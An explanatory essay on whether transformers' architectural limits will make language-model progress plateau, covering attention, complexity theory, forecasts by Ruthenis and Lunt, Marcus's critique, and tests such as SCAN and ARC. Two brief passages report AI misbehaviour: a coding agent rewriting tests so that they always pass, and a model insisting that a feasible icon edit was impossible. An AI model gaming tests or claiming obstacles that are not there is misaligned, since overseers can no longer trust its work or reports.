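# Do the architectural limits of transformers mean that language-model progress will plateau?

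## What transformers are and what the plateau argument claims

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all of today's large ones are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* to improve machine translation. According to the plateau argument, this design, or neural networks in general, cannot properly combine or revise concepts, so language models will level off as assistants to skilled people rather than replace them. Someone who accepts the argument can still agree that the models are useful and will keep getting better at what they already do. The dispute is over whether that improvement will ever be enough for them to replace skilled people.

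### How a transformer writes

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 2017 model used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 model), adds to it a second list that encodes the token's position in the text, and sends the results through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position gather information from other positions, and then a small network processes each position separately.

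Attention works like a lookup in which every entry can match to some degree. For each position the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values according to those shares. For position $i$ looking at position $j$, with keys of length $d$:

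$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{share}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\text{score}_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\text{score}_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \text{share}_{ij}\, v_j$$

In "the dog barked because it was hungry", the position of "it" can take most of its information from "dog". In models that write text, a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions.

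A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) do not change during this process, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of what theorists have proved about transformers.

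Earlier networks processed a text one word at a time, so the number of steps grew with the length of the text. A transformer processes all positions at once, which is why Vaswani and colleagues could train a record-setting translation model in three and a half days on eight chips. The drawback is that the number of steps in a forward pass depends only on the number of layers. Modern models have scores of layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, but a given model uses the same number for an easy question as for a hard one. Much of the debate about architectural limits stems from this tradeoff.

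### What training, written reasoning and tools add

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this process as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pretraining gives the model fluency and broad knowledge. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

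The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. The reward may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, come from an automatic check. Reinforcement learning matters for the plateau argument because a model rewarded for working answers can in principle learn methods that nobody wrote down, whereas a model that only imitates text has human writing as its target.

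A chain of thought consists of intermediate steps that the model writes out and then reads before it answers. Each token requires another forward pass, so the model can now use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that by the end of 2025, gains were coming increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone.

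An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a browser. It can act, observe the result and try again. It can also use an ordinary program for exact calculations and keep notes in files outside the neural network. None of this changes the model's weights either.

### Composing and revising

Composing two concepts means applying one relation to the result of another. In Quanta Magazine's example, a person asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father first finds the father, Nicolas Chopin, and then his birthday. In symbols this is $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is "father of" and $g$ is "birthday of". Sceptics usually mean harder cases, with longer chains or combinations that never appeared in the training data.

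The unqualified claim that transformers cannot compose is false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found one internal step that represented Dallas being in Texas and another that linked Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step and had not simply memorised the answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, but one good example is enough to disprove the unqualified claim. Anyone defending premise (1) below therefore has to specify how long and how unfamiliar a chain of steps must be, and under what conditions, before transformers fail.

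Revising a concept means changing it, and what follows from it, in response to new evidence. A child who thinks whales are fish and then learns that they are mammals should also come to expect that whales breathe air and nurse their calves. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, proposes a test for AI that involves this ability. The system would watch a new film and explain it as well as the average viewer, including the moment when the audience realises that something it had assumed is untrue.

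Revision can happen within a conversation or in the model's weights. If a user tells a model about whales mid-conversation, its answers may reflect every correct consequence until the conversation ends. It is harder to change the weights so that the lesson lasts without damaging the model's other knowledge.

### The argument in three premises

Put "X" for whatever ability is supposed to be missing. The plateau argument then runs:

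1. The architecture cannot do X.
2. Replacing skilled people requires X.
3. Neither a workaround nor a new architecture will supply X soon.

Therefore progress levels off at assistance.

Two forecasts from 2025, Taylor G. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* and Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, defend versions of this view. X can also be an ability other than composition, such as learning on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues that models lack this ability, and that if they had it, laboratories would not need to train them beforehand in skills such as using Excel. The same post is "explosively bullish" about the long term, so in effect it accepts the first two premises but expects the lack of X to delay progress rather than cause a plateau.

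At the end of 2025, the plateau argument's factual starting point was close to the mainstream view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning. The entry on mathematics is now out of date.

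Theorems and laboratory tests address premise (1). A proof can settle it for a precisely described network. A model's failure on a test supports the premise for that model under those test conditions, and a later success by the same kind of system is strong evidence against it.

Test scores cannot establish premise (2), which is about jobs. The useful evidence is whether agents that lack X still finish work an employer would otherwise pay a person to do and, when they don't, whether the lack of X is the reason. An agent may be able to do a job without X, just as most accountants do theirs without being able to do long multiplication in their heads. But evidence from work can also favour the sceptics, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems do well on tests and then worse in real conditions.

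Premise (3) is a forecast about research, and it gets the least argument. The relevant evidence is how long earlier limits lasted after somebody announced them, and whether each fix was general or worked for only one task. Quanta Magazine reports a narrow fix by Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and colleagues, who gave a transformer extra information about the position of each digit in a number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, against about 3% without the change. The magazine judged that such repairs look increasingly like short-term fixes. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with classical, rule-based AI, but he told Hoffmann that a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more", which is too uncertain to support premise (3).

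### Which system has the limit

The claim that "transformers cannot do X" can refer to a single forward pass, a model with a chain of thought, an agent with tools, or deep learning in general. The plateau argument is valid only if its premises all refer to the same one. If a single forward pass cannot do X and skilled work requires X, it does not follow that agents cannot do that work, and an employer would use an agent to replace a person.

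Writing out a chain of thought can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect proofs that a transformer without a chain of thought, computing with realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, some of which can take majority votes. If the model can write intermediate tokens, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it stays inside TC⁰. If the number can grow as any polynomial in that length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, a class that theorists believe is much larger. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can carry out any computation. In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard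 abstract model of a computer, by writing out the machine's history as text and looking up what it needs.

Theorems about a single pass through a transformer, such as those on composing functions, can be correct and still have little bearing on a model that writes out its reasoning. They still matter when a model must answer immediately, and they may help explain why written reasoning is worth the extra computation.

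There is much less theory about the limits of agents, because the programs an agent runs add computing power of their own. Claims about these limits are mostly empirical, such as that agents lose track of long projects or that a small early error spoils everything after it.

Marcus criticizes deep learning in general. In 1998 he reported training small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. He concluded, and still argues in Hoffmann's interview, that neural networks are good at filling in between their training examples and poor at going beyond them. A longer chain of thought doesn't directly answer this objection, because a neural network generates every step. But an agent, a network that can write a program, run it and use the result, is already partly the hybrid he recommends,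 so progress might not plateau even if his claim about neural networks is true.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

A network may fail at a task because no setting of its weights would do it, which is a limit on what the network can represent. Even when a suitable setting exists, training may not find it. Most of the theory deals with limits on representation. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) argues that much of this work is largely detached from how training could produce the relevant abilities.

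*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) demonstrates the gap most clearly. It compares the predictions of seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks. One family of tasks reduces the question about Chopin's father to a chain of lookups in which each result determines what to look up next. Transformers can represent solutions for chains of two or three lookups, but small four-layer transformers trained from scratch on up to 65,536 examples reliably learned only a single lookup. They learned two lookups only at the shortest input length and did not learn three at any length tested.

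The networks failed more dramatically at parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, yet the networks scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on the ones they had trained on. Several theories had predicted that parity would be hard because transformers cannot represent it. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to training, so those theories were probably wrong about why parity is hard.

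For a forecaster, it matters a lot whether a failure comes from a limit on representation or a limit on learning. More data or better feedback may overcome a limit on learning, but overcoming a limit on representation requires changing the system, such as by adding layers or a chain of thought. In the same experiments, small transformers could not learn to determine whether a graph contained a given connection until they received feedback on every connection and not only on the final answer.

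The distinction also weakens the case for optimism. In Altabaa and colleagues' results, predictions that a task would be easy were much less accurate than predictions that it would be hard, because training doesn't necessarily find a solution that a theorist can build by hand. Haotian Ye, who worked on one of the proofs about chains of thought, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the proof is about what a model could do in theory, and that how much of this a real model achieves depends on its training.

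With written reasoning switched off, the five large commercial models that Altabaa and colleagues tested succeeded robustly on only two kinds of task, both of which amount to spotting a single item in a list. They failed on long inputs for some tasks that the small networks had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at the greatest length tested, including chained lookups, but it still failed at long binary addition.

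## Two 2025 forecasts that language models would remain tools

Gary Marcus made an early version of the plateau argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, recognises patterns but often fails on cases unlike its training examples. He gave the example of a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. He also cited a test of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

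OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved at predicting text in a regular way as they trained on more data. Marcus objected that predicting words isn't comprehension and that the regularity might not hold forever. He wanted to add rule-based AI, which works with symbols. A rule such as x = y + 2 holds for every y, even one that nobody has tried. In Nautilus, he cited as evidence a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time so that players can't memorise them. A purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

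Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Laboratories have since added chains of thought, reinforcement learning and tools. The progress since 2022 therefore shows that the field could keep advancing after one method ran into trouble, but it doesn't prove that larger models alone would have been enough.

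By November 2026, Marcus's case was largely about money and reliability. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argued that AI companies train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead, and competition pushes prices down while training costs rise. He also called the models poor at following instructions and pointed to companies that had rehired people after making extravagant claims about AI. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected, and he may have been too early again. He thought Anthropic would be lucky to go public at $1.5 trillion, but six days later, after its first day of trading, the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion.

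Thin profits are weak evidence of a technical limit, because competition can keep profits low even on a product that replaces workers. Unreliability is better evidence, because an employer can't hand a job over to a system that someone has to check at every step.

A week after that post, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's models. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that the models could not have done it alone. On this view, the models were an expert's tools even here. Two forecasts from 2025 give more detailed reasons for expecting language models to remain tools.

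### Ruthenis: islands of competence

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of goal-directed systems, posted *A Bear Case* in March 2025. He argues that a language model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. He therefore thinks it is too generous to describe models, as people often do, as strong in some fields and weak in others. He pictures a model's competence as a set of separate points, one for each problem whose solution was in the training data, plus a small neighbourhood around each. He argues that models seem more broadly capable than this because we have a poor grasp of what the training data contains.

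Ruthenis also argues that users give the models too much credit without noticing. He calls this "eisegesis", which means reading your own ideas into a text. Someone who brainstorms with a model picks out the promising suggestions and drops the rest. This selection feels like a small contribution, but Ruthenis thinks the model on its own would pick the good ideas no more often than chance.

Ruthenis's main objection is that as a project grows, it moves further from anything the model has memorised, and the model loses track of what it is doing. He wrote that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and that game-playing agents got stuck in loops. On his account, larger models last longer because they hold more memorised templates. In the comments he added that he would have expected reasoning models to learn one compact method that let them reason indefinitely. Instead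 they seemed to have a fixed "reasoning horizon", and he expected each extension of it to require steeply more computation.

Another commenter under *A Bear Case* offered a version that is easier to test. The commenter expected future models to manage tasks of any length, provided that a bright newcomer could take over at any moment after a quick look at the notes. The hard tasks would be those that depend on many interrelated facts specific to one project, which no training text contains and which a person takes weeks or months to absorb. Ruthenis replied that even on the first kind of task, the worker has to know which information to keep, which is itself difficult.

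Reinforcement learning depends on having a way to score a model's output. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't easily check whether a conjecture is worth proving or whether a program does what its user had in mind. Programmers were already complaining that Anthropic's coding agent sometimes rewrote tests so that they would always pass. Ruthenis therefore expected reinforcement learning to produce models that were reliable tools for fixed tasks but would "fall flat on their faces" outside them.

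He also saw a difficulty within mathematics and code. A model learns from attempts that succeed, so it can't get started on a problem it almost never solves. If a proof requires 20 good choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly half the time, only about one attempt in a million will work. Commenters made two good replies. The first was that developers can begin with short problems and gradually lengthen them, so that the model always has some successes to learn from. The second was that successes may be less rare than they seem. One commenter cited an experiment in which even a tiny model, with 70 million adjustable numbers, did surprisingly well on mathematics problems when it had 10,000 tries at each. Ruthenis predicted that longer and longer problems would stop helping at some point, because this kind of training draws out abilities the model already has and doesn't create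 new ones. This prediction is more useful to a forecaster than the picture of points and neighbourhoods, because it is about behaviour that can be measured.

Ruthenis predicted that language models would be useful and common tools by the 2030s, but not autonomous workers. Ruthenis also expected that companies that laid off staff in the belief that AI could replace them would lose to competitors that hadn't, and that reports of models innovating by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Ruthenis gave this overall picture a probability of about 80%.

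Ruthenis made one exception. He did not expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics, but he wrote that if they did, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might fail. When a commenter asked what would change his mind, his list included a model doing well on the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for a proof checker. One theorem is not all of mathematics, and an expert guided the models, but the proof is close to the kind of result that Ruthenis said would leave him unable to vouch for his other predictions.

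### Lunt: deep and shallow thinking

Taylor G. Lunt, a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lunt divides thinking into two kinds. Shallow thinking covers recall and conscious step-by-step work, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking is an unconscious search that finds a new and useful connection, such as a clever joke or a scientific idea. Lunt argues that nobody has a step-by-step method for deep thinking, because such a search would probably have to go through an exponentially growing number of possibilities. In Lunt's view, language models have become very good at shallow thinking and have barely improved at deep thinking. They can still do a lot because, by Lunt's estimate, 90% of human thinking is shallow.

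Lunt openly bases the theory on a programmer's intuition from watching models fail on real code. When a commenter pointed to the models' steady gains on benchmarks, Lunt answered that benchmarks mostly measure shallow thinking and that only personal judgement can measure the deep kind. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can always reclassify a solved problem as shallow. Ruthenis's theory has the same weakness, because a defender can say that the solution must have been in the training data. A proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 is hard to dismiss in either way, unless the human collaborator did the deep thinking.

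Unlike Ruthenis, Lunt traces the problem to particular features of the transformer. GPT-3 is very wide for its depth, with 96 layers and 49,152 artificial neurons in its widest parts. Lunt infers that it can't solve a problem that takes more than 96 steps per token. Lunt's example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The procedure takes 111 steps when it starts from 27. Lunt says a model that must give that count immediately can only have memorised it.

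This is roughly right for a single forward pass, though counting steps overstates the difficulty of some problems. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, but a network that adds pairs in parallel needs only ten rounds. The Collatz procedure has no known shortcut of this kind, but its steps are very easy to write down (27, 82, 41, 124 and so on), and a model can do so in a chain of thought.

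Lunt argues next that a very wide network has room to memorise and so is under less pressure to understand. It may learn that correlation isn't causation once for psychology papers and again for software testing, and never form the general idea. It would then struggle to connect distant subjects, because it lacks the concept they share. This is plausible, but Lunt gives no measurements, and Anthropic's work on tracing the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku offers some evidence against it. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness at work in each. Haiku also shared more than twice as much between languages as a smaller model did. This is the reverse of what we would expect from Lunt's argument, although languages are only one test of it.

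A commenter also pointed out that the human brain is far wider than GPT-3 and perhaps shallower. People can react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so the signal passes through at most about 200 neurons in sequence. Lunt replied that nobody does deep thinking in 200 milliseconds, and that signals in the brain can loop for as long as a problem requires. His reply is reasonable, but in making it he drops the claim that width is the problem and relies instead on the transformer's lack of loops.

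### Does a model forget everything after each token?

Lunt's most specific claim is that, without those loops, a transformer sends information through its layers in one direction, writes a token and starts again with its "working memory" wiped. Lunt compares this to solving a hard problem while losing your memory every ten seconds, with only the single word you wrote down each time to help you continue. Several commenters correctly objected that transformers don't work this way.

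Write $x_{t,n}$ for the list of numbers that layer $n$ produces at position $t$ in the text. Layer $n$ works from the lists that the layer below produced at this position and all earlier ones:

$$x_{t,n} = F_n\left(x_{1,n-1},\; x_{2,n-1},\; \dots,\; x_{t,n-1}\right)$$

Here $F_n$ stands for the attention step and the small network that follows it. When the model moves on to the next token, the lists for earlier positions don't change, and each layer can still use the keys and values computed from them. If layer 40 computes something useful at one token, layer 41 can use it at every later token. In GPT-3, every layer has a list of 12,288 numbers at every token, which is much more than a single word.

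Programs usually store the keys and values in a key-value cache. Lunt replied, correctly, that the cache only saves computing time. The argument still fails, because a program that discarded the keys and values and recomputed them would get the same numbers.

The formula does show a real restriction. Information moves up one layer at a time and never down, so a result computed at layer 40 for one token can't reach layer 40 or below for the next. A chain of dependent steps therefore can't continue past layer 96, however long the text is, unless the model writes an intermediate result as a token, which then passes through the layers from the bottom. But choosing a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most about 16 bits, whereas the top layer's output consists of thousands of numbers.

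Part of Lunt's argument still holds. A transformer can't pass its most processed results back to its lower layers in full. It has to express them in tokens, however many that takes, and some kinds of thought may be hard to express this way. A network with loops would not have this bottleneck, although it would have other problems.

When commenters explained the cache, Lunt argued instead that the model loses a smaller amount of information. Within each layer of GPT-3, the small network expands its list to 49,152 numbers and then shrinks it again, and only the shrunken version is available to later tokens. If the network partly detects that a passage is about politics but leaves this out of its output, it has to detect it again at the next token. Radford Neal, one of the commenters, answered that the inputs are still available and that this inner network is only a layer or two deep, so the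 model can redo the work with little compute. Lunt conceded that the loss might be large or small.

Kokotajlo accepted that the design wastes computation but doubted that this would stop progress. He asked readers to imagine that they really did lose their short-term memory every ten seconds, but could think text straight into a file that was always in view. They would be helpless at first, but after years of practice they would learn to think through the file, less efficiently than other people but much better than on the first day. Reinforcement learning gives a reasoning model this kind of practice. Kokotajlo added under *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the first system to outperform human programmers needn't be efficient, just as the first aeroplanes weren't.

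Lunt replied to him that "basically any architecture is technically sufficient if you scale it up enough", which makes the claimed limit one of cost rather than architecture. Lunt believes that deep thinking would take an unaffordable amount of scale, but doesn't estimate how much. The price of computation and the efficiency of training also change from year to year.

In January 2026 Lunt reported that models still made absurd mistakes about once a day. Asked to make a new icon's lines as thick as the old icon's, Claude Opus 4.5 insisted that this was impossible and proposed changing the old icon instead. Lunt also admitted having less to say about the architecture than about how badly the models worked in practice. Lunt now emphasized one limit more than before, that models don't update their weights while they think.

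### How the forecasts fit the three premises

Under premise (1), that the architecture cannot do X, Ruthenis argues that language models cannot stay on course through a long and unfamiliar project, and Lunt argues that they cannot think deeply. Ruthenis generalises from failures he saw in early-2025 models. Lunt adds a mechanism, but it establishes a limit only for a single forward pass. A commenter under *My AI Predictions for 2027* observed that even solid proofs of such limits tend to show that language models "cannot do X by means Y". The Collatz example fits that description well, since the model can count the steps if it writes them out but not if it works silently.

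Lunt and Ruthenis both support premise (2), that replacing skilled people requires X, but both also weaken it. Lunt expects some careers that need only shallow thinking, such as transcription, to disappear, and fiction and AI research to be safe until models can think deeply. But if 90% of human thinking is shallow, most skilled jobs must contain a lot of it. Ruthenis describes a possible result, in which a senior programmer with AI models does the work of a senior programmer and a team of juniors. The company then needs fewer juniors, even though no model has done a whole job from start to finish. Assistance of this kind can replace people, so the plateau argument needs a reason why the human share of the work would stay large.

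Ruthenis and Lunt differ most on premise (3), that nothing will supply X soon. Ruthenis thinks few new ideas are missing and guessed that they would take 5 to 15 years. He thinks the idea that ends the plateau might be "a slight tweak" to today's design, and he fears that it would lead to human extinction within a year. Lunt expects a longer wait, because networks with loops are hard to train and to run in parallel. When pressed for a date by which AI would outclass the best human programmers, Lunt said 2050 but called the guess "essentially worthless". Kokotajlo replied that if the lack of loops is the bottleneck, companies will soon notice and spend heavily to remove it.

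The best challenge to premise (3) came from commenters who doubted that AI needs a breakthrough. Ruthenis had argued that inventors didn't arrive at the aeroplane by improving carriages. One commenter, Thomas Kwa, replied with the example of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which participants had cut the training time fifteenfold through 21 improvements to almost every part of the system. Kwa also noted that the transformer itself built on a series of earlier inventions, and that a graph of how well language models predict text shows basically no jump when the transformer arrived.

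Ruthenis still expects AGI to come from some currently unfashionable line of research, just as cars replaced horses without descending from them. But he withdrew the claim that small steps can't connect one technology to another, and said his argument was about where designs come from, not how smoothly performance rises. Performance matters more for forecasting jobs, since employers won't mind whether the system doing the work is still a transformer. The contest is also limited as evidence, because its participants only reduced the computation needed to train the same small model. A long run of such reductions leads to a new ability only if more computation can produce that ability.

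## Tests of recombining old concepts and learning new ones

Ruthenis and Lunt argued mainly from watching models fail at real work. The claim that neural networks can't combine concepts properly goes back to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Researchers have since developed scored tests of it.

### What Fodor and Pylyshyn argued

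Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the observation that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that the mind works with symbols that have parts, as sentences do. The thought that John loves Mary contains a symbol for John, one for Mary and one for loving, and the rule that assembles them in one order can also assemble them in the other.

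A neural network needn't work like this. One network could have a single unit that switches on for "John loves Mary" and nothing that represents "Mary loves John", while another could handle both. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing about being a network favours the second design, so a theory of the mind as a network doesn't explain why human minds are all systematic. If a network did reliably manipulate symbols made of parts, they would have said it was just the hardware running a symbol system.

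The 1988 argument, then, is that networks don't have to be systematic, not that they can't be. This matters a great deal for explaining the human mind, but much less for predicting what engineers will build. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the explanatory version of the argument to current AI. Drawing on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, it argues that networks become systematic only with the help of extra assumptions, and that the many techniques for improving them are patches of this kind. That may be right, but for a forecast it matters only whether the patches work.

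### Concepts as positions in a space

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore later raised a related objection. A network represents a concept as a list of numbers, or a position in a space where similar concepts are close together. Paul Churchland, another philosopher, had proposed that a concept's meaning is its position. Fodor and Lepore replied that two networks with different training have different spaces. To say that "dog" is in a similar place in both, we must already know that their axes stand for the same things, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. On this view, a concept's similarities to other concepts don't fix its content.

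They also argued that the typical example of a combined concept can't be worked out from the typical examples of its parts. A typical pet is a dog and a typical fish might be a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish.

Connectionists, who defended the network view, had decent replies to much of this. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell suggested comparing distances instead of positions. If "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "teapot" in both networks, the two share a structure even if their axes differ. They trained networks with different sizes and input encodings to sort colours, and found that the distances matched well. This deals with the problem of comparing networks, but it doesn't explain what ties either network's "dog" to actual dogs.

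On combination, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how to build structure out of lists of numbers. Each participant gets a list, each role gets another, and a kind of multiplication (the tensor product, written ⊗) binds them together:

$$\text{John loves Mary} = \text{John} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{Mary} \otimes \text{loved}$$

Swapping John and Mary gives the other thought, and a network can recover who did what from the total. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that this allows systematicity but doesn't guarantee it, repeating the 1988 complaint. Experiments were needed to settle whether ordinary training produces a systematic network, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the results of the first thirty years as inconclusive.

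### SCAN: the verb "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) reports the best-known of these experiments. In its test, SCAN, a network has to translate simple English commands into sequences of actions. "Jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. There are 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. Each command has one correct translation, so anyone who knows the words and the grammar can translate them all correctly.

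When Lake and Baroni trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. But a random split leaves the test commands very similar to the training ones, so a network can do well by combining familiar pieces.

In a harder test, the experimenters trained the networks on every command that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score fell to 20.8%, partly because the networks ended their answers too early. When the experimenters supplied the correct length of each answer, the best score rose to 60.2%, so just under half of the failure came from stopping at the wrong point.

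The third test is closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In training, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, but saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. A person who knows what "run twice" means and learns "jump" understands "jump twice" at once. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When the same test was run with "turn left", the score was 90.3%, apparently because the networks had also seen left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left".

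The lists of numbers that the network uses to represent words suggest why it failed on "jump". On a scale where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but "jump" reached only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The network had not learned to represent "jump" as a verb, so what it had learned about other verbs didn't carry over. When Lake and Baroni added eight commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data, the score rose to 38.3%, and with 32 commands it reached 88.4%. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many more examples than the single one that people need.

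These were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. Transformers were still new, so SCAN can't by itself establish a limit on them. Some other networks of the time did better. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a large improvement from a recurrent network that handled word order and word meaning in separate parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes another improvement from convolutional networks, a design that came from image recognition, although the convolutional networks' errors still followed no rule.

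### Training a transformer to be systematic

In 2023 the same two researchers published a partial answer to their own challenge in Nature. They used an ordinary small transformer and changed only the training. The network trained on many thousands of short episodes, each with its own invented word meanings, rather than on one language. In each episode it saw some example commands with their translations and then had to translate new ones. Because the meanings changed every time, memorising them was useless, and the network had to learn how to pick up a word from an example and combine it with others. The researchers call the method meta-learning for compositionality.

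The researchers compared the network with 25 people who learned a made-up language of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. People gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, but the researchers had included such mistakes in its training.

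A network trained this way made errors on fewer than 1% of the held-out "jump" commands in SCAN, but it got everything wrong on the length test. It also failed on sentence structures more complex than those it was trained on.

This result counts against premise (1) of the plateau argument, that the architecture can't do X, when X is using a new word in familiar patterns. A standard transformer did this once the training rewarded it, so the original failure came from a limit on learning, not on what a network can represent. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point still partly holds, because the network became systematic only in the ways it had practised. The failure on longer outputs also looks a lot like the trouble later models had with long sums and puzzles.

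### Chollet's definition of intelligence

SCAN tests whether a network can apply rules that its training data illustrates. François Chollet, an AI researcher who then worked at Google, wanted to test whether a system could work out a rule it had never met. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that a high score at chess or an exam tells us little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill at any fixed task with enough data or hand-written knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical detail, his formula amounts to an average over many tasks of

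$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty measures how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. A person who learns to drive in twenty hours learns far more efficiently than a program that needs a million hours to drive equally well.

To measure this, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and then a new input for which the solver has to produce the output. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. One from the public set begins with this pair, where G is green, Y is yellow and dots are black:

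```
input            output
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
. . G . . .      . . G . . .
. G . G . .      . G Y G . .
. . G . G .      . . G Y G .
. . . G . .      . . . G . .
. . . . . .      . . . . . .
```

The rule that fits every pair is to fill whatever the green squares completely enclose. A solver might first guess that any black square with green on all four sides turns yellow. That fits the first pair, but in a later pair a green outline surrounds a space two squares wide, and the whole space turns yellow even though no square in it has four green neighbours. Another guess is that black squares between two green ones turn yellow, but some green shapes have a gap, and nothing inside them changes colour. Most people see the correct rule in seconds because they already have the idea of an enclosure. They still have to notice that it applies here and drop the guesses that fail.

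So the puzzle tests composition and, on a very small scale, revision, but not whether a solver can invent an idea as basic as enclosure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that the benchmark may measure aptitude for this class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### Scores on the grid puzzles

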